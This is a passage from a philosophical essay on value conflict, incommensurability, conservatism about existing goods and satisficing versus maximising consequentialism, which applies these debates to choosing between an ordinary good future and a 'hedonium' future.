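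One future can still be best even if goods conflict. Suppose a society has ten units of effort to divide between two goods, so that x + y = 10. It can't have ten units of each, but if the value of the result is x × y, the best division is five of each, with a value of 25. Economists routinely solve problems of this kind. Berlin also recommends trade-offs between values such as liberty and equality, and suspects that utilitarian solutions do good more often than not. A maximiser can agree with him that every future involves some loss, and still look for the one with the best balance.

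Some of these conflicts would also matter less in a very large future. One society could cultivate Roman pride while another, on a different planet, cultivated humility. But a judge still couldn't give the same offender both full punishment and mercy. Distance also wouldn't resolve an example Berlin takes from the philosopher Giambattista Vico, who believed that the Homeric Greeks were cruel and oppressive, and that only a society like theirs could have created the *Iliad*. If he was right, people who wanted new works of that kind would need a cruel society somewhere to produce them.

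Berlin's claim that values have no common measure is harder for a maximiser to accept. He held that the values of different civilisations are incommensurable, and thought it absurd to say that Racine is a better poet than Sophocles. When two goods conflict, he saw no clear answer to how much of one to give up for the other. The formula x × y gave a definite answer only because it already fixed how much each good was worth relative to the other. If nothing fixes that, there may be many reasonable compromises and no best one.

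Berlin also had a political reason for distrusting the ideal of perfection. Anyone who believes that mankind could be happy and just for ever will find it hard to call any sacrifice too great, and he attributes this reasoning to Lenin, Trotsky and Mao. The Russian radical Alexander Herzen had already objected that the deaths are real while the ideal remains out of sight. A careful maximiser would account for this by multiplying the benefit by its probability. But suppose a plan will kill a million people and has one chance in a thousand of saving ten billion. The expected number of lives saved is ten million, so the calculation favours the plan. Berlin advises making the avoidance of extreme suffering the first public obligation, and remembering that drastic measures seldom turn out as expected. A maximiser could treat the second point as a reason to doubt the one-in-a-thousand estimate,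 but she would have to give up the calculation to accept the first as a fixed priority.

### Two careers and a small pay rise

Chang uses what she calls the small-improvement argument as a precise test of whether two goods share a common measure. Ronald de Sousa introduced the argument, and Joseph Raz and others developed it.

Suppose you have to choose between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, with the details filled in so that neither seems better than the other. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary would improve the legal career, but it still wouldn't seem better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been equally good to begin with, the raise would have made the legal career better than the philosophical one. So the original legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one, and the two are not equally good.

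A value function cannot represent a case where neither law nor philosophy is better, and slightly improving law still doesn't make it better. The function must give law a higher number than philosophy, a lower number, or the same number. If the number is higher, law is better, and if it is lower, law is worse. If the numbers are the same, raising law's number by any amount makes law better.

Your preferences violate completeness, because you neither prefer one of the careers nor are indifferent between them. Treating you as indifferent both between law and philosophy and between better-paid law and philosophy would preserve completeness but violate transitivity. The original legal career would be at least as good as philosophy, and philosophy at least as good as the better-paid legal career. Transitivity would then require the original legal career to be at least as good as the same career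 with $1,000 more, but you prefer the better-paid one. In either case, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't apply to you.

The obvious objection is that one of the careers is better, or they are exactly equal, and you can't tell which. Chang answers with a choice between a cup of coffee, which is sharp and pungent, and a cup of jasmine tea, which is soothing and fragrant. Neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. It is hard to believe that you are missing some fact here, because you know how the drinks taste to you.

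People are less authoritative about careers, so Chang also imagines a committee deciding which of two candidates has shown more philosophical talent. Its members read everything the candidates have written, collect opinions from around the world and argue at length. They conclude that neither has shown more talent, and they regard this as a verdict rather than a failure to reach one, because the evidence seems to them to support it. Chang thinks anyone who calls such judgements mistaken must explain why careful people keep making the same mistake.

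This is persuasive about candidates whose work a committee has read, but less so about the distant future. Nobody has compared common-sense utopia with a universe of hedonium in nearly that much detail, or knows what either would be like to experience. If we can't say which is better, that may be only because we know too little about them.

Another objection is that "better" is vague, in the way that "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and perhaps a legal career is neither clearly better than a philosophical one nor clearly not better. The economist and philosopher John Broome has defended a view of this kind. In a later paper, Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone is compatible with vagueness, so she needs a separate argument against the vagueness view. She argues that if we settle a borderline case of baldness by decree, there is nothing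 more to find out about whether the man is bald, whereas if we simply decide to call the legal career better, we still don't know how the two careers compare.

Most philosophers who accept the small-improvement argument conclude that the two careers are incomparable. Chang thinks they may be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad sculptor called Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang finds it implausible that a small change in one respect could make a comparable pair incomparable. If we work back up the series, then, Mozart remains comparable with each sculptor, including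 Michelangelo.

We should be suspicious of arguments that proceed by many tiny steps, since people have used such steps to "prove" that a man with a full head of hair is bald. Chang recognises the resemblance but denies that her argument depends on the same trick. Other philosophers remain unconvinced, and *Parity and Comparability* objects to this part of her case in particular. The dispute matters for hard choices because Chang believes we can justify choosing one option over another only if the two are comparable, so parity would make many choices rational that incomparability would leave arbitrary. In either case, a maximiser could not rank every future by giving each a single number.

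### Choosing without a single scale

You can maximise without assigning a number to everything, because you only have to avoid choosing an option when a better one is available. Suppose you can have the legal career, the same career with $1,000 more, or the career in philosophy. Maximising rules out the first because the second is better. Nothing is better than either of the other two, so you may choose whichever you like. Choosing philosophy is not satisficing, because you have not turned down anything better.

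For example, suppose we score each career out of ten for pay and for interest. Suppose also that it is reasonable to give pay anything from 40 to 60 per cent of the weight, and interest the rest.

| | Pay | Interest | Total if pay has 40% of the weight | Total at 50% | Total at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 7 | 3 | 4.6 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Better-paid law | 7.1 | 3 | 4.64 | 5.05 | 5.46 |
| Philosophy | 3 | 7 | 5.4 | 5 | 4.6 |

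Let us call one career better than another only if it has the higher total on every reasonable weighting. Law with a small pay rise is then better than law without it. Neither is better or worse than philosophy, because philosophy has a higher total than both when pay has 40 per cent of the weight and a lower total than both when it has 60.

Chang expects that for most pairs of careers, enough extra money would make one of them better, and she says that exceptions are hard to find. The same holds for futures, which limits how far the argument can be used to defend ordinary goods. If a universe of hedonium scores 1,000 for happiness and an ordinary future scores 0.6 for each good, hedonium wins easily even when happiness has only 40 per cent of the weight. Doubt about the exact weights can justify keeping friendship and knowledge when the alternative is a slightly happier future, but not when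 it is an astronomically happier one. A pluralist therefore still needs a ceiling on happiness or something like it.

Doing without a single scale can also cause problems when you make several choices in a row. Suppose you have the better-paid legal job and someone offers you the post in philosophy. It is no worse, so you may accept. Later, someone offers you the ordinary legal job. That is no worse than philosophy, so you may accept it too. You have now given up $1,000 a year for nothing, although neither decision was wrong on its own. You can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one you have already given up. This rule is sensible, but it makes what you may choose depend on your past choices as well as your current options.

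### Keeping something good when a better one is available

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that the past matters even when we know which of two things is better. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) describes a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when we could replace it with something of greater value. Suppose a town could replace its old library with a slightly more beautiful one on the same site. If only the amount of beauty matters, the town should do it. On Cohen's view, people who want to keep the old library need not be making a mistake.

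Cohen distinguishes two ways to value a thing for more than the amount of value in it. One is to value it as the particular thing it is. An admirer of the library wants that building to survive, and would not regard an equally beautiful one as a full substitute. The other is to value it because of one's own relation to it, as someone might value the library because she learned to read there. Few parents would exchange their child for a slightly kinder and happier one, even if they were sure to love the new child just as much. Cohen adds, more briefly, that we must accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to our wishes. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* notes that the resulting bias is not absolute. A town that cherishes its library may still pull it down to build a hospital.

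In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon questioned more generally whether valuing something means producing more of it. Someone who values friendship has reasons to be loyal to her friends, take an interest in their lives and spend time with them. She may also have some reason to help other people make friends, but this is a small part of valuing friendship. If she betrayed one friend to gain several new ones, she would increase the number of friendships but show that she does not understand what is good about them.

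Scanlon's example is compatible with friends sometimes having to compare options, as when someone must choose between visiting one friend in hospital and keeping a promise to another. Chang points out that we can compare options by how well they respect a value, whatever happens as a result, as well as by which leads to the best state of affairs. A good friend can therefore look for the most loyal thing to do without trying to maximise loyalty in the world.

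### Whether the attachment is only status quo bias

Psychologists and economists have a less flattering explanation of why people prefer what they already have, which is status quo bias. In a typical experiment, two groups choose from the same options, but only one group is told that a particular option is the current arrangement. That group is significantly more likely to choose it. Researchers have found this pattern in choices of investments, health plans and electricity services. Jacob Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, begins with New Coke, which the Coca-Cola Company introduced in 1985. It had done much better than the old drink in blind tastings, but American customers rejected it because they objected to losing the original.

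Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the Reversal Test, a way to detect when such a preference is irrational. If someone opposes a change in one direction, we ask whether she would also oppose one in the other. People who object to technologies that would raise human intelligence usually object to lowering it as well. They must therefore think the present level is better than any nearby level, and it would be a surprising coincidence if it were. Bostrom and Ord ask them to justify this belief, and suspect bias if they can't.

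Cohen's admirer of the library would oppose replacing it with a building that is slightly more beautiful or slightly less beautiful. She can explain this without claiming that the library has exactly the right amount of beauty, because either replacement would destroy it. On Nebel's account, anyone with a good enough justification passes the test. He thinks a bias towards existing things of value can be fully rational. A deeper reason to prefer something can depend on its already existing, even though being the current arrangement is not itself a reason to prefer it.

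People disagree about whether this justification is good enough. Critics of status quo bias think that a thing's mere existence, and how long it has existed, are irrelevant to how good it is. The Reversal Test can't settle whether they are right, because it presupposes some view about which justifications are acceptable. It is more useful for identifying people who appeal to attachment where attachment is implausible, as when a customer says she is attached to an electricity supplier she has never thought about.

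Nebel also argues that critics who hold a subjective theory of reasons have little ground to call the bias irrational. On such a theory, a person's preferences give her reasons and can be criticised only if they are uninformed or arbitrary. More information might change the preference of someone who keeps a bad job because she doesn't know what else is available. But in many experiments, people who know just as much about the alternatives still prefer the current arrangement. The critics could stipulate that rational people must ignore which option is the current one, but that would make the bias irrational by definition without explaining what is wrong with it.

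*Warrants to conserve* (2021) tries to avoid the charge of bias. It finds in Cohen's essay four explanations of why we shouldn't sacrifice existing valuable things, rejects three and develops the last. On this account, certain features of a thing, or the value that depends on them, directly make it something to conserve. We would then protect an ancient forest because of what it is like, and its being part of the status quo would not be an extra reason to protect it. This leaves open which features matter, and a consequentialist may suspect that they are just the ones that make the forest valuable.

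### Counting attachments in the total

Consequentialists have tried to show that they can account for everything in Cohen's examples. Travis Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, proposes that people become attached to the things that make up their lives, including things of no special value, and that breaking an attachment is painful. This gives us a reason to favour a thing someone is attached to over one nobody is attached to. Even a strict hedonist can accept this reason, since she already counts pain. But if the pain were all that mattered, a pill that painlessly dissolved everyone's attachment to the library would remove the objection to replacing it. Many people who love the library would regard the pill as part of the same loss. The explanation also can't apply to undiscovered cave paintings, which some would think it wrong to destroy even to make room for finer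 ones.

A pluralist can also count a thing's survival as valuable. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) notes that she can value historical significance for its own sake, not merely for the pleasure it gives. A new building can't have the old one's history, however beautiful it is, so the old building may have been more valuable.

She can also count destruction as a loss of value. Suppose the old library is worth 9, the proposed one is worth 10, and destroying a valuable building subtracts 2. Keeping the old library gives 9 and replacing it gives 10 − 2 = 8, so the town should keep it. If the site had been empty, the town should have built the better library, because 10 is more than 9. If an architect offers a building worth 12, the town should accept, because 12 − 2 = 10, which is also more than 9. A single value function can therefore produce the judgements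 a moderate conservative would make, as long as it evaluates the whole history of the town and not only the final library.

The bias would do little to settle the choice between common-sense utopia and hedonium. It would count against destroying the Earth's people, forests and cities to make room for pleasure machines. But distant galaxies contain no libraries or friendships that we know of, so filling them with hedonium would destroy much less of what anyone cherishes. Because the bias is not absolute, someone who believes that hedonium is worth astronomically more than anything on Earth can also accept the bias and still conclude that the gain would far outweigh the destruction.

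The penalty on destruction works less well when destroying one thing would save others. Suppose the town could demolish one medieval church to build a flood barrier that would save two equally fine ones. Maximising the value function means demolishing the church, because losing one church subtracts 2 and losing two subtracts 4. Many people who love old churches would reluctantly agree. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* finds some intuitive support for the stronger view that our reasons to preserve historically significant things are weightier than their value alone would suggest. A conservative might then explain her refusal to demolish the church as respect for the town's heritage.

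The stronger view is much more plausible for Scanlon's example. If betraying one friend would prevent two other people from betraying theirs, a maximiser who deducts the same amount for every betrayal has to recommend it. She can avoid this by deducting more for her own betrayals than for other people's. If betraying one friend now would prevent her from betraying two next year, she also has to deduct more for a betrayal now than for a later one. With enough adjustments, she can describe any loyal friend as maximising something.

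The drawback of these adjustments is that people no longer share a ranking of outcomes. I would rank a world in which I betray my friend below one in which you betray yours, and you would do the reverse. Each of us could still choose an outcome that no other outcome beats on our own ranking. But if someone asked which of the two worlds was better, we would have to ask for whom, and Thomson thought that we should have asked this at the start. A group that wanted to steer the future towards the greatest value could agree to reduce agony and preserve what they all cherish, but they could not use a different ranking for each person as their common target.

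## Whether it is reasonable to stop at good enough

People who agree that one future is better than another may still disagree about whether they have to choose the better one. Someone who keeps an old library because she is attached to it has a reason to turn down a finer one. A satisficer may have no such attachment. She thinks what she has is good enough, and she doesn't want more.

### Simon's search rule

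Herbert Simon, an American economist, introduced satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people and firms decide when they don't know all their options and can't work out all the consequences. They often set an aspiration level, the least they would be satisfied with, and take the first option they find that reaches it. Michael Byron, in his *Introduction* to a collection of essays on satisficing, notes that the idea has since influenced computer science, political science, evolutionary biology and philosophy.

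Such a rule can be the best one for a maximiser to follow. Suppose a woman selling her house receives one offer a week. Each offer is equally likely to be $70,000, $80,000 or $90,000, old offers stay open, and each week of waiting costs her $4,000. If her best offer so far is $70,000, another week will improve it by 1/3 × $10,000 + 1/3 × $20,000 = $10,000 on average, so she should wait. If her best offer is $80,000, another week will improve it by an average of only 1/3 × $10,000, or about $3,333, so she should sell. She does best by accepting the first offer of at least $80,000.

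Real sellers don't know the probabilities and have to guess at a sensible level. A maximiser can accept that too, because calculating takes time she could use for something else. If people who always seek the best turned out to be less satisfied with what they get, she would have another reason to stop looking early.

Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, treats Simon's rule as a way to save on search costs, and so as a means to maximising. Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, reads the economists as making a stronger claim, that a firm might be content with satisfactory profits even when looking for more would cost it nothing. But Simon expected a firm that knew of several satisfactory options to choose the best, so a seller who followed his rule would not take $80,000 from one buyer while another was offering $90,000.

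### Slote's moderate person

In his two lectures on moderation at Stanford University in April 1985, Slote defended the stronger claim that a rational person can know that one option would be better for her and still choose another because it is good enough.

He begins with a man who is moving to another town and asks what he considers a good price for his house. The man isn't anxious about failing to sell, and he isn't so rich that more money would mean nothing to him. In a later version of the case, his agent brings him a firm offer in the range he considers good. The man accepts at once, even though the buyer doesn't expect an answer for several days and he could wait without risk to see whether a better offer comes in.

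In another example, you are at the office in the afternoon. You had a good lunch and are neither hungry nor full. There is a refrigerator of free snacks next to your desk, and you know you would enjoy one. You are not on a diet, too busy to eat or worried about spoiling your dinner. You still don't take one, because you are fine without it.

In a third case, taken from fairy tales, the hero has a single wish and asks for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life. He could have asked for more, and he may well admit that he would be better off if he had. Slote observes that fairy tales are full of lessons about human folly, yet they don't generally treat this wish as foolish.

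The Epicureans recommended moderation because it makes life more pleasant overall, but the office worker expects no later pleasure for skipping the snack. He also differs from an ascetic, who tries to have as little enjoyment as he can, within limits. A moderate person wants more enjoyment up to a point and then wants no more.

A maximiser may suspect that these people are still maximising. Perhaps a snack isn't good for someone who doesn't want it, or the hero fears that a fortune would corrupt him. Slote agrees that some people have such motives but sees no reason to assume that everyone does. He compares the suspicion to the old argument that nobody is unselfish. Someone who dies to save others may be acting on her strongest preference, but it would be absurd to conclude that she was seeking her own greatest good. What a person wants can differ from what is good for her, so she can decline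 something good for her because she doesn't want it.

This shows that people can satisfice in the strong sense, but Slote allows it less often than his examples suggest. Two of his critics asked whether the moderate seller should refuse a firm offer of $90,000 if he already had one of $80,000. Slote answers that he may take the higher offer. Holding out for more money can be "grubbing", but accepting a higher price already offered is not, and in ordinary life nobody can be sure he will never need another $10,000. The answer is sensible, but it weakens the example of the seller. If the seller accepts early because he dislikes grubbing, a maximiser can count that dislike as a disadvantage of waiting. The snack and the wish are better evidence for Slote's claim.

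### Pettit's demand for a reason

In 1984, Slote and the philosopher Philip Pettit debated the subject in a symposium called *Satisficing Consequentialism*. Pettit agreed that being good enough is a reason to take an option, but argued that the person choosing also needs a reason to take it over a better one. According to Pettit, the hero has a reason to ask for a comfortable income but no reason to ask for that instead of a fortune. He therefore considered such choices irrational.

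In *How to Think about Satisficing*, Tucker distinguishes two people who are easily mistaken for each other in this dispute. Mary wants as much good as she can get, but she sometimes takes less because another consideration outweighs the difference. Suzy doesn't much care about getting as much as she can, and takes the lesser good because it gives her what she really wants. Pettit doesn't object to choices like Mary's, and a hero who fears being corrupted by wealth is like her, so Slote needs to defend Suzy.

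Slote offers two replies. The first is that we often choose rationally without having a reason to prefer what we choose. He recalls a story that the politician Arthur Balfour once spent twenty minutes trying to decide between two staircases that led to the same party. Balfour should simply have picked one, even though the staircases were equally good and he had no reason to prefer either. But the hero does have a reason to prefer the fortune, because he would be better off with it.

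Slote's second reply is more promising. A fortune is much more than the hero needs, and a moderate person may treat that as a reason to decline it. A maximiser won't accept this reason, but an egoist won't accept the reasons for helping other people either. It is still hard to explain why not needing the money is a reason to decline it. If the extra money would bring worry, declining it is good for the hero, and he is like Mary. If it would bring no trouble, his lack of need seems to show only that his reason to take it is weak, and a weak reason should be enough when he has no reason to decline.

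Some philosophers deny that deciding what to do is always a matter of weighing reasons, because they think some reasons require us to act while others only justify acting. The taste of a chocolate bar would justify crossing the room to get one, but you make no mistake if you stay in your chair. This account is plausible for small pleasures but harder to believe about larger goods. If a woman could have ten more healthy years without burdening herself or anyone else, and declined them because she had lived long enough, most of us would look for a further explanation, such as grief or exhaustion. If we found none, we would think she was making a mistake.

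The fairy tale is harder for the maximiser if the hero may ask for any finite sum and every extra coin would make him slightly better off. He could always have done better by naming more, so there is no best wish. Either every wish is irrational, or people can sometimes rationally take less than they could have had. Many philosophers think he could reasonably name some very large sum and stop. A satisficer should welcome that conclusion, but it doesn't apply where one of the options is best. Nor does it explain why the hero should stop at a comfortable income when he could as easily have asked for a billion dollars.

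### Settling for less on other people's behalf

The people in Slote's examples give up something of their own or, at most, their family's. He thought ordinary morality also lets us do less good for others than we could. According to satisficing consequentialism, an act is right if its consequences are good enough, even if another act would have had better ones.

The main attraction of this view is that it is less demanding. If morality requires us always to produce the best consequences, we act wrongly when we go to the cinema or buy a spare pair of shoes, because the money could do more good elsewhere. It also becomes impossible to go beyond the call of duty, since nobody can do better than the best. If we are only required to reach a threshold, acts that exceed it can be admirable but optional.

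James Dreier's *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't* (2009) accepts ethical satisficing but rejects rational satisficing. One defence of this contrast is that moral and rational judgements count different reasons. Suppose a woman could give half her savings to people in extreme poverty. The gift would be morally better than keeping the money, but her own plans for it may be reason enough to keep it. She could then justify choosing the morally worse option. But a judgement about what she has most reason to do, all things considered, already counts her plans along with the needs of the poor. If it still favours the gift, she has no further reason that could justify keeping the money.

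On this defence, moral satisficers can answer Pettit's objection but rational satisficers can't. Slote could accept much of it. He says that a moderate person may do the best thing for him to do without getting the best result for himself. On that view, the hero doesn't go against the balance of his reasons, because one of them is that a fortune is much more than he needs. The dispute is then about whether that is a good reason, and Pettit's discussion ends with the same question.

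The defence also applies only to people who would have to give something up to do more. Chappell's *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good* discusses a case from Tim Mulgan in which Achilles can magically rescue any number of people from poverty. He deliberately chooses a number that leaves some people poor and says the result is good enough, although rescuing the rest would have required no sacrifice from him. Almost everyone thinks he acts wrongly, even though he has done a great deal of good. The office worker may leave a snack in the refrigerator because the loss is his own, but the people Achilles leaves in poverty bear the losses from his choice.

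### Two readings of "good enough"

A satisficing theory has to specify how much is enough, and Thomas Hurka distinguished two ways to do this. Let V(a) be the value of the outcome of act a, and V* the value of the best available outcome.

- Absolute-level satisficing: a is permissible if V(a) ≥ n, where n is a fixed amount. If no available act reaches n, only an act with V(a) = V* is permissible.
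- Comparative satisficing: a is permissible if V(a) ≥ r × V*, where r is a fraction such as 0.9.

Suppose n is 100 and r is 0.9. In a prosperous country, a government can choose between policies worth 100 and 150. The absolute rule allows either, but the comparative rule excludes the first, because 100 is less than 0.9 × 150 = 135. In a country after an earthquake, the choice is between policies worth 40 and 44. The absolute rule requires the second, while the comparative rule allows either, because 40 is more than 0.9 × 44 = 39.6. The comparative rule is therefore more lenient than the absolute rule where people are suffering most. Hurka finds the absolute rule plausible for some kinds of value, and the comparative rule implausible.

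The comparative rule also needs a scale with a non-arbitrary zero, which a utility function doesn't provide. If every option is bad and the best is worth −100, a threshold of 90% of the best value is −90, so even the best act falls short. Slote combines the two readings, suggesting that an act is acceptable if its consequences are both very good and close enough to the best.

People who disagree about whether common-sense utopia is good enough may mean different things by "good enough". Everyone in it is wonderfully happy, so it would meet almost any absolute standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill's "mostly great" is a comparative standard, and a common-sense utopia that scored 0.1 on their scale would not meet it.

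A threshold may be more attractive for some goods than for others. Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014), points out that a formal principle can be plausible for one set of values and not for another. Nietzsche wanted society to be organised for the greatest excellence of its few best members. That view is at least understandable in someone who cares about excellence, but nobody wants society to make its happiest members as happy as possible. Similarly, Hurka finds absolute-level satisficing very attractive for subjective values, such as the enjoyment of a snack after a good lunch. It seems less natural for a good like knowledge. A mathematician who stops one step from an important proof because she has already proved enough seems to have missed something about why mathematics is worth doing. A pluralist could reasonably accept a threshold for comfort but not for knowledge.

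### Preventing a better outcome

In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) formulated several versions of the view and argued that each allows people to make things worse for no good reason. Suppose that 100 units of value are enough, and that doing nothing will lead to an outcome worth 150, while pressing a button will lead to one worth 100. The absolute rule lets you press the button, because 100 is enough. The comparative rule, with r at 0.9, forbids this but would let you press a button that led to an outcome worth 135. Bradley called such acts the gratuitous prevention of goodness.

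Describing this in units of value makes it sound milder than it is. In an example of Mulgan's, a trolley carrying ten people is rolling towards a cliff. You can save them all by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander whose body will fall onto the track and stop the trolley. Shooting the bystander saves ten people but kills one, so it does about 90 per cent as much good as pushing the sandbag. A rule that treats 90 per cent of the best as enough therefore permits the murder.

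Maximisers who would kill the healthy visitor for his organs can at least reply that one death is less bad than five. Joe Slater points out in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023) that the satisficer cannot defend killing Bob in this way, because using the sandbag would have been better by her own standard.

Bradley's objection applies to theories on which only outcomes matter. A satisficer could escape it by adding a separate rule against harming people, but consequentialists usually deny that harming someone differs in itself from failing to help. The usual suggestion, which fits consequentialism better, is that people may do less than the best only when doing better would be hard on them.

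### Making room for cost and effort

Jason Rogers proposed a theory of this kind in 2010. Chappell describes it as permitting a worse choice only when the morally better ones would require a greater sacrifice from the agent. If pressing Bradley's button is no easier than leaving it alone, you must leave it alone, and Achilles must rescue everyone. The woman with savings may still keep some of them, because giving them away would be a considerable sacrifice.

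This brings back the problem with murder in another form. If I may let a stranger die rather than spend several thousand dollars to save him, and harming is no worse in itself than failing to help, then it is hard to see why I may not kill a stranger to gain the same amount. In both cases, the stranger dies and I am several thousand dollars better off than I would otherwise have been. Bradley had already considered adding personal sacrifice to the theory and concluded that it didn't succeed.

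Chappell, the philosopher who objected to Yudkowsky's account of moral disagreement, prefers to measure the burden in willpower. He asks us to imagine someone who could save many lives by donating part of her savings, which she has never thought of doing. Then he imagines that she has set up the same donation while sleepwalking, has half got used to the idea in a dream, and only has to refrain from cancelling it. The money is the same, but he thinks morality is more demanding in the first case because donating takes more mental effort. Similarly, exercise may be good for a lazy person, and even pleasant once she starts, so she gives up little or nothing by doing it, but it is still hard.

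His rule gives each person in each situation an effort ceiling, X. An act is permissible if it does at least as much good as every alternative within a willpower limit. That limit is X or the willpower the act itself would take, whichever is higher. Suppose X is 2 and a woman has these options.

| Option | Willpower | Good done |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Give a little to an effective charity | 2 | 40 |
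| Give a lot to a badly run charity | 6 | 50 |
| Give a lot to an effective charity | 6 | 90 |

It would be wrong for her to do nothing, because she could do 40 units of good with 2 units of willpower. The small gift is permissible, because nothing within the ceiling does more good. The large gift to the effective charity is beyond the call of duty. But it would be wrong to give a lot to the badly run charity, even though this does more good than the small gift, because she could do 90 units of good with the same effort.

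Chappell sets the ceiling at the effort a person would need to make to act with adequate concern for others and so avoid fair blame. A selfish man has a high ceiling because treating people decently takes him a lot of effort. If he becomes kinder, his ceiling falls. Someone who longs to press Bradley's button out of malice must make whatever effort it takes to resist. Chappell's answer about killing for money is that a killer is usually vividly aware of his victim, while most of us are barely aware of the strangers our money could save. He thinks ignoring a need right in front of us shows less concern for others, so killing is usually more blameworthy than letting someone die.

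The theory is still strict about how people use the effort they do make. Chappell considers this its most serious problem. Training for a marathon takes willpower that could have gone into doing more good, so the theory seems to forbid it. He replies that a lifelong policy of never making an effort for oneself would be extremely hard to keep up. Slater gives a more trivial case, in which you get up from the sofa and walk to a vending machine. If a cola would make you happier than a lemonade and both take the same effort, buying the lemonade is wrong under the theory, even though the theory was meant to excuse people from always doing what is best.

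Slater's main objection is that the theory also permits far too much. He starts from a case by Joe Horton in which two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can do nothing, save one child and lose both your arms, or save both children and lose both your arms. It seems that you needn't sacrifice your arms, but that if you do, you must save both children. Chappell's rule gives this result, since saving both takes no more effort. Slater then makes saving the second child very slightly harder by giving her a cold, which you know you will catch if you touch her. Saving only one child is now the best you can do at that exact level of effort, so the rule permits you to leave the other to die.

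He gives a general recipe for such cases. Suppose X is 0, and you can do nothing, spend 5 points of effort to do 10 units of good, or spend slightly more effort to do 10,000. The rule permits all three. The second option can even be a murder. Suppose you would lose your legs whether you went to push the sandbag or to shoot Bob. You may then do nothing, but if shooting Bob would take slightly less effort than pushing the sandbag, you may also shoot him.

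An obvious repair is to compare each act with alternatives that take roughly as much effort. Slater objects that we then have to decide where a level of effort ends. Suppose someone finds any donation from £50 to £99 about equally hard, but £100 harder. If £50 saves one child and £100 saves two, the revised rule might require her to give £99, which saves one child and buys a few presents. We could let her compare £99 with £100 as well, but she would then have to compare £100 with slightly more, and so on. Together, these small steps could lead back to the extreme demands that satisficers wanted to avoid.

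Slater also considers a test based on how much extra good each extra unit of effort would do. This handles the child with the cold, since a tiny effort would save a life. But he imagines a woman who hates Bob so much that walking towards the sandbag instead of the gun would be agony. Pushing the sandbag would take her far more willpower, so the extra good per unit of effort is low and the test permits her to shoot him. We could instead measure the effort a typical person would need, but then the theory would no longer make allowances for people who find ordinary duties unusually hard.

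These cases damage Chappell's formula more than the idea behind it. He says that an act is permissible if a competent, well-informed person with adequate moral concern might do it. No such person would give up her arms for one child and then abandon the other to avoid a cold, so the idea gives the right answer where the formula fails. But if we rely on the idea, we lose a precise rule and have to judge directly whether someone has shown enough concern.

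Slote sets a threshold for value, and Chappell sets one for burdens. *When Enough Is Not Enough* (Weber, 2025) instead proposes that the ratio of value to burden should be high enough, and leaves open whether burdens consist of lost welfare or of effort. In Slater's recipe, the second option does 10 / 5 = 2 units of good per point of effort. If the third takes 5.1 points, it does 10,000 / 5.1, or about 1,961. A threshold between those figures would rule out the second option and keep the third. But a high ratio can't be sufficient on its own. Someone who does 2 units of good with 0.001 points of effort, which might only involve holding a door open, has a ratio of 2,000, higher than the third option's. A theory based on ratios therefore also needs a standard for how much good a person should do in total.

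### Ranking acts without a threshold

Slote himself suggested a more radical solution in 1985, scalar consequentialism, and Frances Howard-Snyder and Alastair Norcross later defended versions of it. It ranks acts from better to worse and draws no line between right and wrong. Giving $100 to a good charity is better than giving $50 and worse than giving $200, and on this view there is nothing more to know about the morality of the three gifts.

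Any threshold can look arbitrary beside such a ranking. Suppose Jane could give an extra $499 and so move from just below the threshold of duty to just above it, while Joe could give an extra $500 without crossing a threshold. As Chappell notes, consequentialists should prefer that Joe give the extra money, because it does more good. The maximiser's threshold is no less strange than the satisficer's, since it counts an act that falls a penny short of the best as wrong, along with atrocities. In a society as fortunate as common-sense utopia, someone who cared intensely about the missing penny would seem unhinged.

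Critics complain that people can't work out what to do from a ranking. Slote answered that it gives plenty of guidance to someone who always prefers the morally better option. It can't guide someone who wants to do the least that morality requires, and Slote thought the fault might lie with that person. But most of us are sometimes in that position. We aren't going to do the best we can, and we want to know how far short we can fall before others may reasonably resent it.

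Chappell concludes that the three kinds of consequentialist are answering different questions. The strength of our reasons is a matter of degree, as the scalar view implies. We have most reason to produce the best outcome, but we avoid blame by showing adequate concern for others, which usually takes less. This division is convincing, although anyone who accepts Slote's snack example will deny that we always have most reason to choose the best. It also means that removing the threshold may not make morality less burdensome. Case argues in *Rethinking Demandingness* that neither satisficing nor scalar consequentialism is less demanding than the maximising kind. Someone who learns that she isn't obliged to give away her savings, but has overwhelming reason to, may still feel burdened.

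On all these views, more good is better. The hero of the fairy tale turns down something better only if a fortune would make him better off. The woman who makes the large gift goes beyond her duty because her gift does 90 units of good and the small one would do only 40. A rule that permits her to stop at 40 doesn't change the value of the larger gift. If common-sense utopia scores 0.1, showing that humanity is permitted to settle for it would not raise its score. To show that a supposedly better future is no better, someone would have to argue about value itself, for instance that it has an upper limit that an ordinary good future nearly reaches.

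Whether it is reasonable to settle also depends on what people alive now would have to sacrifice to do better. If the best feasible future demanded terrible sacrifices from them, they might be blameless for choosing common-sense utopia. If they could reach either future with equal ease, they would be closer to Achilles, who could have rescued everyone without sacrificing anything. The comparison is exact only if the better future would help people who will exist in any case. If its extra value came entirely from creating more happy people, choosing the smaller world would leave nobody in poverty, and whether that choice was wrong would depend on whether there is any reason to create happy people at all.

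## Whether people who always seek the best are less satisfied

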